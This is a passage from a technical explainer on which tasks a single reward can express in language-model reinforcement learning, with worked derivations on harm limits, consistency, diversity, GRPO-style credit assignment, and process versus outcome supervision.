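The same words can also describe a task about the model's overall behaviour, which is to prefer the policy with less average harm and use average helpfulness only to break ties. Rewards can express such tasks only to a limited extent, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities of responses, so a policy that chooses randomly between two others has a value between theirs.

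Strict priority ranks a model that always refuses above one that gives a good, safe answer 99.9 percent of the time and a harmful answer 0.1 percent of the time. If a safe answer earns 1 and a refusal earns 0, the reward for a harmful answer has to be below −999 to produce the same ranking. If harmful answers occur once in a million responses, it has to be below −999,999, so no single finite penalty is enough for every rate of harm. Skalse and Abate prove this more generally for two measures, as long as neither is constant and they don't rank all policies the same way or in exactly opposite ways.

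A single reward can still identify the right optimum in this example, because always giving the safe answer is best under strict priority and under any reward that scores that answer highest. But the single reward fails to rank imperfect policies correctly.

### Limits on averages

A cap on average harm is easier to express. If a policy is acceptable whenever its average harm is at most 0.1, the reward R = −C, where C is harm, gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. This meets Abel and colleagues' range standard, which allows acceptable policies to have different values.

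Adding a minimum for average helpfulness generally makes the task impossible to express with a reward. Suppose a full answer to a prompt has helpfulness 10 and harm 4, and a refusal has 0 for both. A policy is acceptable if its average helpfulness is at least 5 and its average harm is at most 2. Always answering is too harmful, and always refusing is not helpful enough. Answering half the time is acceptable, because the averages are exactly 5 and 2. A reward that expressed the task would have to give this policy a higher value than the other two, but under any reward its value is the average of theirs.

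One reward is still enough in some cases, such as when every policy that meets the harm limit also meets the helpfulness minimum. Two rewards, each with its own threshold, can always express both limits, because that is how the task defines them.

Dai and colleagues have a slightly different objective, which is to find the most helpful policy among those that meet the harm limit. Skalse and Abate study the complete ranking for this objective, which orders policies that miss the limit by how close they come to it and the rest by helpfulness. They prove that no single reward gives this ranking unless the limit never matters, no policy can do better than just meet it, or the two measures rank all policies the same way.

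### Answer both or refuse both

Some requirements compare a model's behaviour on different prompts. For example, OpenAI's researchers asked o3 for the same technical details about igniting fireworks in two slightly different wordings. It gave full instructions in response to one and refused the other.

Suppose a designer would accept either treatment, provided the model is consistent. The two prompts, x₁ and x₂, arrive in separate conversations, with shares ρ₁ and ρ₂. For each prompt i, answering earns aᵢ and refusing earns rᵢ. The four deterministic policies have these values:

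| Response to x₁ | Response to x₂ | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Answer | Yes | ρ₁a₁ + ρ₂a₂ |
| Refuse | Refuse | Yes | ρ₁r₁ + ρ₂r₂ |
| Answer | Refuse | No | ρ₁a₁ + ρ₂r₂ |
| Refuse | Answer | No | ρ₁r₁ + ρ₂a₂ |

The values of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as those of the two unacceptable ones, since each sum contains all four terms once. Both acceptable policies therefore can't score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the acceptable policies tie for the highest value, the unacceptable ones tie with them. ∎

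This derivation is the same as the one for the alternating robot's two-state task, with the actions in one state relabelled. Adding the robot's first action to the state solved the problem there. Here the state already contains all of one conversation but nothing from the other, so even a reward computed from every token can't depend on whether the two responses are consistent. If one user asked both questions in the same conversation, the second response could receive a terminal reward for matching the first.

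There is also no problem if the designer knows which treatment is right, because a reward for answering both prompts, or for refusing both, is easy to write. OpenAI's safe-completion reward takes this approach to the fireworks question by penalizing dangerous details in the response, however the user words the question. The problem remains when either treatment would be acceptable but the prompts should be treated equally, for example when people of different nationalities ask the same question about tax law.

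Limits on averages offer a partial solution, which we can derive from Miura's method. Suppose the prompts are equally common. Answering x₁ earns (1, −1), answering x₂ earns (−1, 1) and refusing earns (0, 0). If both averages must be at least zero, the two consistent policies pass because they average (0, 0), while the inconsistent ones fail because one of their averages is −½. But a model that answers each prompt half the time also passes, even though half the time, when two users ask one question each, one will get an answer and the other a refusal.

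### Asking for variety

A requirement for varied answers has the same structure, except that it concerns responses to a single prompt. Suppose many users ask for a name for a cartoon fox, two names are equally good, and the designer wants the model to use both. As with rock, paper and scissors, no fixed reward makes the even mixture the only optimum, because always giving one of the names scores at least as well.

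A fixed bonus for unusual names doesn't help, because the model can then always give the name with the largest total. Recent methods therefore measure variety within a group of responses that the model has just generated:

- *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses a classifier to decide which responses have the same meaning. If two of four responses match, each of those two has a diversity of 2/3 and the others have 1. Training combines this number with a quality score.
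- *SetPO* (2026) calculates how much each response contributes to the variety of its group and adds a multiple of that amount to the response's advantage.
- *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) converts responses to numerical vectors and rewards distance from the group's centre. It gives no diversity reward when all the responses in a group are too similar.

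In each case, the reward for a response depends on what else the model wrote. A name that earns a large bonus while it is rare loses the bonus once it becomes common. The argument about the two names doesn't apply to these cases because it requires a fixed reward for each prompt and response.

### What the KL penalty makes expressible

The KL penalty changes which tasks a fixed reward can express. It follows from the formula behind DPO that any policy π* that gives a positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference model is the only optimum for the reward

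$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This is true even if π* chooses randomly, so a fixed reward can now make "use each fox name half the time" the only optimum.

But the designer has to know both the desired probabilities and the reference model's. Suppose the reference model gives one name 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent. If both names get the same score, the optimal policy keeps the 9-to-1 ratio whatever β is. To make the names equally likely, the rarer one must score β log 9 higher, which is about 0.22 at β = 0.1.

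A small β also makes the balance sensitive to small errors in the scores. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. At that value, an error of 0.01 in the difference between the two scores changes the optimal odds by a factor of about 22,000. Training usually stops before it reaches such an optimum, but the penalty can't be relied on to keep answers varied.

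A set of several acceptable policies remains inexpressible under the equal standard, because the penalized objective has only one optimum.

The two-prompt task can't be expressed under the looser range standard either. The same is true if "answer" and "refuse" are replaced with any two fixed distributions over responses for each prompt, such as answering 99 percent of the time and answering 1 percent of the time. The penalty for each prompt depends only on the distribution chosen for that prompt, so it becomes part of aᵢ or rᵢ in the table. The two sums are still equal, so the consistent policies can't both score higher than the inconsistent ones.

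### The weight behind a harm limit

A constrained task with one best policy is easier to express with a single reward. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the limit as an average cost of at most d, and *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) includes the KL penalty in the objective. With both choices, the constrained optimum is also the optimum for the single reward R − λC for a suitable fixed λ, as the following derivation shows.

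For a given λ, the policy that maximizes this reward with the penalty is

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y))/\beta}.$$

If the average cost of π₀ is already within the limit, λ = 0 is enough. Otherwise, we raise λ until the average cost of π_λ is exactly d. This works for any limit above the lowest average cost the available responses allow, because the average cost falls continuously as λ increases. Write J_β for the average of R minus the KL penalty. For any policy π that meets the limit,

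$$J_\beta(\pi)\le J_\beta(\pi)-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-d\big)\le J_\beta(\pi_\lambda)-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[C]-d\big)=J_\beta(\pi_\lambda).$$

The first inequality holds because π meets the limit, the next because π_λ is optimal for R − λC, and the equality because its average cost is exactly d. No policy that meets the limit has a higher objective than π_λ. ∎

The weight depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose some prompts are risky and the rest never lead to harm. On a risky prompt, answering has helpfulness 1 and cost 1, and refusing has 0 for both. The reference model answers half the time, β is 1, and the average cost over all prompts can be at most 0.1.

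| Share of risky prompts | Average cost with λ = 0 | Required λ | Risky prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.073 | 0 | 73% |
| 20% | 0.146 | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.366 | 2.39 | 20% |

If the designer chooses λ = 1 for a training set with 20 percent risky prompts, but 50 percent of the prompts users later send are risky, the average cost rises to 0.25, well above the limit. The table also shows that the limit on average cost lets the model answer most risky prompts when only 10 percent of prompts are risky.

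Without the KL penalty, only λ = 1 could make it optimal to answer exactly half of the risky prompts. At that value, answering and refusing would score equally, so answering all of them would also be optimal, even though it would break the limit.

In theory, then, some fixed weight should work as well as Safe RLHF's adjustable one. The seven weights that Dai and colleagues tried may not have included it, since they tested nothing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. Changing the weight during training may also help an imperfect training process reach a better policy. The multiplier's practical advantage is that the designer can set an acceptable level of harm and let the program find the weight. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* instead trades off reward and cost while the model generates text, which avoids retraining it.

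### Scoring several responses together

Neither a fixed weight nor a multiplier can express "answer both or refuse both", but a score for a pair of responses can. Give the pair 1 if the model treats both prompts the same way and 0 otherwise. If the model answers the prompts with probabilities p₁ and p₂, independently, its expected score is

$$p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Answering both prompts or refusing both scores 1, answering only one scores 0, and answering each half the time scores ½. This derivation assumes that the program can identify which prompts belong together and sample a response to each before it assigns the reward.

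Researchers have tested scores of this kind on several responses to the same prompt. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, use this approach, called *set reinforcement learning*, to make a model try different ways of solving maths problems. The score of a set of n responses is

$$f(x,y_1,\dots,y_n)=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}r(x,y_i)\Big)\cdot\frac{\text{number of different strategies}}{n},$$

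where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another language model, acting as a judge, groups the responses by strategy.

Suppose two strategies, A and B, always give the right answer. When responses are scored in sets of two, a model that always uses A scores ½, because its two responses use only one strategy. A model that picks A or B at random scores 1 when the responses differ and ½ when they match, for an average of ¾. Random choice is now strictly better, even without a KL penalty.

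One can still calculate the average contribution of a single response. Against a model that always uses A, a response that uses B contributes to a score of 1, and a response that uses A contributes to a score of ½. The scores are reversed against a model that always uses B. Orney and colleagues point out that the equivalent reward for a single response therefore changes with the policy, so the method doesn't reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning.

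To save computation, the program generates a moderate number of responses and reuses them in many overlapping sets. For example, eight responses form 70 sets of four. The program subtracts the average score of all sets from each set's score, then credits each response with the average of these differences across the sets that contain it. Every token in the response receives the same credit, as in other group-based methods.

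Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 maths problems with eight responses per prompt. They compared Poly-EPO with GRPO, a common group-based method, and with GRPO plus a diversity bonus for each response. The main measure was pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20 percent, while both versions of GRPO did worse than the base model with as few as 32 attempts. Poly-EPO also did at least as well when the researchers took the most common answer from many attempts.

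During training, the number of different successful strategies grew under Poly-EPO and eventually shrank under plain GRPO. This is weaker evidence than the pass@k results, because the same model counted the strategies and scored variety for Poly-EPO's reward. All the maths experiments started from one small model, so they don't show how the method works for larger models or for requests without a checkable answer.

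Scoring sets of responses is harder for the judge, which has to compare all the responses to each prompt and follow detailed instructions well enough to recognize a strategy despite differences in wording. Sharing credit across a set also makes it harder to tell which response earned it. A set with one correct response and one wrong response that uses a different strategy scores ½, the same as a set of two correct responses that use the same strategy. Orney and colleagues intend this, because it encourages the model to keep trying new approaches that don't work yet. In safety training, however, a harmful response could get credit because the rest of its set was good. A designer could avoid this by giving zero to any set that contains a harmful response.

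*SPIRAL* (2026) also gives all responses in a set a shared reward, but without a separate diversity function. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) has the model write several different answers within one response and rewards it for how many are correct. The final state contains the whole set, so an ordinary terminal reward can express the task. However, the variety exists only within that response, so two users who each ask for a single answer may still get the same one.

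## One outcome reward for a long solution or a multi-turn task

A maths solution can run to thousands of tokens, and an agent that plans a trip may exchange dozens of messages before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Training for such tasks often uses a single *outcome reward*, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A widely used method is *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

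### The same credit for every token

Like the group-based methods described earlier, GRPO subtracts the group's average score and gives every token in a response the same credit. It also divides by the standard deviation, so the advantage for response i is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

where G is the number of responses sampled for the prompt. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each token of a correct solution gets 1.73 and each token of a wrong one gets −0.58. If only one solution were correct, its tokens would get 2.65, because rare successes count for more. If all eight solutions have the same score, the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

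Equal credit looks crude, but REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient algorithm, gives it too. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The middle expression treats the response as one action. The last expression gives each token the return that follows it, which is R for every token when the reward is terminal and the discount is 1. The two are equal because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Han and Hu show that subtracting the group's mean score only scales the average gradient by (G − 1)/G. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes how much weight each prompt gets.

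### Where the two descriptions diverge

This equality requires responses from the current model. In practice, a program generates a large batch, splits it into smaller ones and updates the model after each. From the second update on, the responses come from an older model, π_old. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each sample by how much more likely it has become:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}w_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

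A sequence-level method multiplies the whole response's gradient by the product of the token weights w_t, while a token-level method multiplies each token's gradient by its own w_t. Han and Hu point out that the two methods estimate the gradients of different objectives, because the token-level weights correct for the choice made in each state but not for how often the model reaches that state.

The four-response tree shows the difference. Suppose the old policy is the reference model and the new policy is the earlier mixed policy, which chooses *a* first with probability 3/4 and then *a* again with probability 3/4. The expected score rises from 1 to 1.375. Relative to the mean, aa scores 1, ab scores −1 and the others score 0. The sequence ratios are 2.25 for aa and 0.75 for ab, so the estimated gain is (2.25 − 0.75)/4 = 0.375, which is exact. The token ratios add up to 3 for aa and 2 for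 ab, which gives (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25. This estimate is too low because the new policy reaches the state (x, a) three quarters of the time, up from half under the old policy.

But the exact ratio is unusable for long texts. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1 percent more likely, the product is about 21,000, and a few such responses dominate the update. PPO and GRPO therefore use token ratios and *clip* them, maximizing

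$$\min\big(w_t\hat A,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big).$$

With ε = 0.2, a token stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20 percent if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20 percent if its advantage is negative.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward. Their method, GSPO, gives the whole response one ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

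$$s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}.$$

It then clips the response as a whole. The limits in the experiments were 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. At the upper limit, the probability of a 1,000-token response has risen by 49 percent, since 1.0004¹⁰⁰⁰ is 1.49.

They trained a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. After one update, about 10 percent of the experts active for the same response had changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate. GRPO converged properly only with a workaround that reused the experts chosen before the update. GSPO trained stably without the workaround and achieved better results with the same amount of computation, even though it discarded a share of tokens about 100 times as large as GRPO did.

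Exact importance sampling can't explain this success, because the geometric mean is not the exact ratio. In the tree, it gives aa a weight of 1.5 instead of 2.25. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested whether clipping explains the success instead, by removing the importance weights from GSPO but keeping the clipping of whole responses. With the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and maths problems, the learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped, though the paper describes this result as preliminary.

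Clipping whole responses has its own drawbacks. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it discards every token in a response over the limit, including those whose probabilities barely changed, and that large changes at individual tokens can average out in a response within the limit. *HISPO* (2026) argues that GSPO doesn't distinguish between segments of a solution. Researchers still use GSPO for long tasks. For example, *ACLArena* (2026) uses it for every stage of its agent training because of its stability.

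### The charge that GRPO is supervised learning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that two assumptions make the usual description of language-model training a degenerate MDP. The first is that the state is just the list of past actions, so generating a response amounts to assembling one arm of a contextual bandit. The second is that every token gets an equal share of the outcome reward, so the algorithm does not identify which decisions mattered.

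From this they derive that GRPO reduces to *filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model writes several answers, a checker marks them right or wrong, and the model trains on the marked answers before writing new ones. The derivation drops the KL penalty and assumes that all token ratios stay within the clipping limits. Since the advantage is the same for every token in a response, it moves outside the sum over tokens. With right-or-wrong rewards, each prompt then has only two advantage values. The positive one sets how strongly GRPO raises the log-probability of correct answers, and the negative one sets how strongly it lowers that of wrong answers.

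The experiments compare GRPO with three versions of the supervised method, which weight right and wrong answers equally. The table gives accuracy in percent for two sizes of Qwen-2.5. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and in Countdown the model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number.

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
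| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| Correct answers only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Wrong answers only | 55.27 | 0 | 76.04 | 0 |
| Both | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

With both kinds of answers, the supervised method came close to GRPO in three of the four columns. It also came close on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, scoring 91.5 percent compared with GRPO's 92.1. But the two methods are not interchangeable in every setting. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH-500, which is harder, GRPO scored 34.0 percent and the supervised method 49.4, compared with 40.8 before training.

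### What the reduction does and doesn't prove

The algebra is correct under its assumptions, but it doesn't depend on text or on a tree of states. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 raises the log-probability of the actions that led to success, whether the agent is a language model or a robot. Calling this supervised learning would mean that much of reinforcement learning is supervised learning.

The role of wrong answers makes the relationship clearer. Let p be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. Differentiating p and 1 − p gives

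$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big|\,\text{correct}\big]=\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p},\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big|\,\text{wrong}\big]=-\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{1-p}.$$

Making correct answers more likely and making wrong ones less likely therefore push the model in the same direction on average, toward a higher p. Apart from GRPO's scaling by length, fine-tuning on both is policy-gradient training for accuracy. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning instead imitates a fixed set of examples, which the model didn't write, and has no wrong answers to make less likely.

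A small sample of wrong answers is less informative than a small sample of correct ones, because making one wrong answer less likely moves probability to all the others, most of which may also be wrong. This could explain the zeros for Countdown, and Samineni and colleagues suggest that harder tasks need positive examples. But low starting accuracy alone doesn't explain the zeros, because the 0.5B model scored below 0.1 percent on both tests before training and still learned GSM8K from wrong answers. Adding wrong answers to correct ones raised the larger model's Countdown score by 12 points and lowered the smaller model's by 6.

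Credit assignment is still meaningful when the state contains the whole history. If a chess position is replaced by the list of moves that led to it, and the only reward comes at the end, some moves are still blunders. In the four-response tree, the second token matters after *a* but not after *b*. PPO's value network is trained to estimate such differences in the same MDP that Samineni and colleagues criticize. Their reduction doesn't apply to PPO, because PPO gives each token its own advantage. Their experiments suggest that per-token advantages made little practical difference, since PPO scored 91.8 percent on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, almost the same as the other two methods.

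They also blame the degenerate MDP for answers growing longer during training. GRPO divides each response's total by its length, so in the earlier example, the penalty of 0.58 for a wrong answer is 0.0058 per token if the answer has 100 tokens but 0.00058 if it has 1,000. On Countdown, wrong answers got much longer late in training under GRPO and under the supervised method trained on both correct and wrong answers, but not when that method was trained on correct answers only. However, the division is a choice in the loss. The REINFORCE gradient doesn't include it, and the variant Dr. GRPO removes it while keeping the same states and rewards.

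### A value for the prompt alone

*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on the bandit description. Its value network takes only the prompt as input and predicts the chance V(x) that the model will answer correctly. Every token in the response gets the advantage R − V(x). If the network predicts 0.8, each token of a correct answer gets 0.2 and each token of a wrong one gets −0.8. This requires only one response per prompt, whereas GRPO needs a group to calculate its mean. SPPO still computes ratios and applies clipping per token, so the bandit view applies only to the advantage.

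They trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested them on five sets of maths problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| GRPO, 8 responses per prompt | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |
| SPPO with a 1.5B value network | – | 58.56 |

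SPPO leads GRPO by about one point, which is weak evidence that it performs better. But it reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster.

PPO did badly because its value network could distinguish right solutions from wrong ones only near the end, which Wang and colleagues call the *tail effect*. The problem is that the network had learned little about the middle of a solution. Small advantages for the last tokens aren't a fault in themselves, since an exact value function would also come close to the final score by then. PPO also failed when the researchers gave its value network the same loss function as SPPO's, which rules out the loss as the main cause.

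These results show that token values were hard to learn in this setting, but they don't show that unfinished solutions have no useful value. Davidov and colleagues' network, described earlier, could predict failure partway through a solution well enough for its predictions to be used to decide when to stop.

*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu et al., 2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer sequence-level clipping when there is no value network. GRPO subtracts the average score for the prompt, while an exact advantage subtracts the value of the current state. The difference between these baselines averages out in REINFORCE but not in the clipped token-level objective, so an update with that objective may make the policy worse. Treating the response as one action removes the difference and restores the guarantee of improvement, as long as the method doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. PPO also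 has such a guarantee, but only if its value function is perfect.

### Replacing the history with the current board

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, agree that using the action history as the state is a problem, but they propose changing the state and keeping the sequential description. In many tasks, different histories lead to the same situation. A model that reads only the current situation doesn't have to learn that those histories are equivalent.

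The paper's simplest example is a combination lock with ten positions in a row. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. A small network given the position, which has ten possible values, learned the combination within 30,000 training steps. A network given only the list of past actions, which can form 1,024 different sequences of length ten, had not reached the goal after 800,000 steps.

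They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on three grid puzzles, giving a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. The model chose one move at a time. One of the three, Futoshiki, is a number puzzle with inequality signs between cells. The table gives the average percentage solved over 128 attempts per puzzle.

| What the model reads | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting board and all moves so far | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
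| All boards and moves so far | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| The current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |

On Sokoban and Futoshiki, most of the improvement came from showing the current board, and removing the history helped further. During testing, a second model predicted the board after each move, so the system didn't need access to the real puzzle.

In another experiment, the program gave both kinds of model the exact optimal advantage of every move. The model that read the current board still scored higher on Futoshiki, at 64.8 percent compared with 54.8, so reading the board does more than make credit assignment easier. The model that read only moves had solved almost nothing with a terminal reward, so its 54.8 percent here suggests that credit assignment was a large part of its difficulty, although this experiment also skipped the initial supervised training.

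The main limitation is that Yuan and Xie required the model to output moves without any reasoning. When they let it reason, it often wrote out future boards, which gave it much of the information that the compact state provides. The results therefore apply to models that must act without writing out boards, and they do not show how much a compact state would help a model that reasons at length.

### Judging the outcome or every step

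Another response to sparse rewards is to collect more of them. *Process supervision* gives feedback on each step of a solution, while *outcome supervision* gives one reward for the whole solution. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check every reasoning step and trained a model on their labels to pick out correct maths solutions. This improved performance by about 8 percent over training on final answers, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023).

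Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether outcome supervision inherently needs much more data. They take n solutions written by one policy, π_off, each with only its total reward, and fit step rewards whose sums match the totals as closely as possible. They then use the fitted rewards to predict the expected score J(π) of another policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the error of the prediction is at most

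$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}(s,a)}.$$

Here H is the number of steps, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, and d is the probability that a policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there. The candidates must include the true reward function. C is large when the new policy often does something the old one rarely did.

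Surprisingly, C compares single steps. A more obvious argument would compare the probabilities of whole trajectories, and that ratio can be exponentially larger. Standard guarantees for process supervision also use C, so outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data. That can still be a lot more, since with 100 times as many steps, this bound requires a million times as many solutions for the same accuracy.

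Comparing single steps has no advantage in the token-level tree, because the last state and action identify the complete response, so the largest step ratio equals the largest trajectory ratio. In the four-response tree, the ratio between a policy that always writes aa and the reference model is 2 at the first token and 4 at the second, which is also the ratio for the whole response. With 100 such choices, it would be 2¹⁰⁰. Outcome and process supervision still have similar guarantees, but both may require an impossible amount of data. Compact states help because many histories share each state. Yuan and Xie's own theory relies on the same kind of ratio.

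Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. But their theorem assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, and human labels can contain information that the final answer lacks. If two mistakes in a solution cancel out, the answer is correct and the outcome reward is 1, but a person checking each step would mark both mistakes.

Outcome data can also supply step scores directly. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model on final answers and states that, with optimally tuned parameters, the model's score for a partial solution estimates the chance of eventual success. A sharp drop in this score marks the first likely error.

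Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy is a safe process reward, while a Q-function can make a worse policy optimal. If the scores of ba and bb in the tree rise from 1 to 1.8, response aa is still the best, with a score of 2. Under the reference model, the Q-values of its two tokens are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Those for ba are 1.8 and 1.8, which add up to 3.6, so training on Q-values would favor ba. The advantages add up to 0.6 for aa and 0.4 for ba. Each total is the response's score minus 1.4, the average score for the prompt, so the advantages rank the two responses correctly.

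### Conversations and turns

When a model talks to a user or calls a tool, the user's messages or the tool's output become part of the state, so the model's tokens alone no longer determine the next state. A conversation can go badly because of what the user said. The argument that generating text is just choosing one arm of a bandit, token by token, relies on deterministic transitions, so it doesn't apply here.

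A designer can treat each turn as a single action, so that the state is the situation before the model's turn and the action is its complete reply. Hu and colleagues point out that a one-turn task is then a bandit, while a task with several turns is an ordinary MDP with random transitions. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses PPO with one discount between turns and another between tokens, which lets a designer give later turns less weight without penalising long replies.

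Hu and colleagues' method, SeeUPO, treats each turn as a separate agent and updates the last one first. The last agent learns to finish well from whatever point the conversation has reached. The agent before it then learns which replies lead to good outcomes, given the improved last agent. To account for this improvement, the program multiplies a conversation's advantage by the ratio of the new to the old probability of the later replies. If the update made a recorded last reply 1.2 times as likely, the program multiplies the advantage for the preceding turn by 1.2.

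This order provably leads to the best policy overall when each turn has its own policy. But the practical version uses one network for all the turns, so updating the first turn can also change how the model behaves in the last.

The experiments used AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks across simulated apps, and the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, a test of tool use. Each task had at most ten steps and a reward only at the end. The table gives average accuracy across the two benchmarks, in percent.

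| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.16 | 30.22 |
| PPO | 42.77 | 39.42 |
| GRPO | 40.89 | 42.43 |
| GSPO | 37.44 | 39.32 |
| SeeUPO | 53.07 | 60.80 |

GRPO and GSPO both collapsed during training in one of the four settings, Qwen2.5 on AppWorld. The lead over GSPO is less convincing than it looks, because Hu and colleagues set the clipping limit to 0.2 for every method, hundreds of times wider than the limits Zheng and colleagues used for GSPO. At that width, GSPO would rarely clip anything. The lead over GRPO and PPO doesn't have this problem. Updating the turns in reverse order worked better than the other orders Hu and colleagues tried, as the theory predicts.

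### When the judge knows more than the agent

So far, the state has contained everything the reward depends on, but in agent tasks the reward may depend on facts the agent never sees. Chen and colleagues trained models to choose repeatedly among five options with unknown average payoffs. The model sees a summary of how many times it has tried each option and the average result. One of their rewards uses the true average payoff of the chosen option, which only the program has access to. Given the same summary and choice, this reward can be 1 in one run and much lower in another, so it isn't Markov in what the model sees.

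Hidden information alone causes little difficulty for the Markov reward framework. Suppose an assistant tells customers whether their ticket is refundable, and the judge checks a booking record the assistant can't open, scoring a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0. If 70 percent of the tickets are refundable, answering "yes" earns 0.7 on average and "no" earns 0.3. Replacing the judge's score with these averages gives a Markov reward that ranks all available policies in the same order. The replacement also works in longer conversations, provided the context keeps everything the agent has seen and written, because the probability of a hidden fact given that context then doesn't depend on the agent's policy.

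It fails when something the agent did is no longer in the context. Suppose a model acting as a travel agent quotes a flight in euros or dollars. Long search results then push this message out of its context, and it quotes a hotel. The customer accepts either currency but wants both prices in the same one. The judge reads the full transcript, but at the second quote the model's shortened context is the same whichever currency it used first. Let e₁ and d₁ be the rewards for euros and dollars in the first quote, and e₂ and d₂ those in the second.

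| First quote | Second quote | Judge's score | Return under a Markov reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euros | Euros | 1 | e₁ + e₂ |
| Dollars | Dollars | 1 | d₁ + d₂ |
| Euros | Dollars | 0 | e₁ + d₂ |
| Dollars | Euros | 0 | d₁ + e₂ |

As with the alternating robot, the first two returns have the same sum as the last two, so no Markov reward can rank both consistent policies above both inconsistent ones. The full transcript forms a tree, but in the contexts the model sees, two paths merge when the first quote disappears.

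A program can still train the model on the judge's score, which is highest on average when the model always uses one currency. But the model's state doesn't determine the reward for a second quote in euros. That reward averages 0.9 if the model starts with euros 90 percent of the time and 0.2 if it starts with euros 20 percent of the time. A value network that receives the same shortened context therefore has to relearn these values as the model changes. If the model chooses each currency with equal probability in both quotes, the expected gradient is zero even though half the conversations fail.

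The reward becomes Markov again if the state also keeps one word, the currency of the first quote. A compact state therefore has to include whatever the judge's score depends on, as well as what the task requires. The current Sokoban board is enough when the reward depends only on solving the puzzle. If the judge also took off a point for pushing the same box twice in a row, the state would need to record which box the model pushed last.
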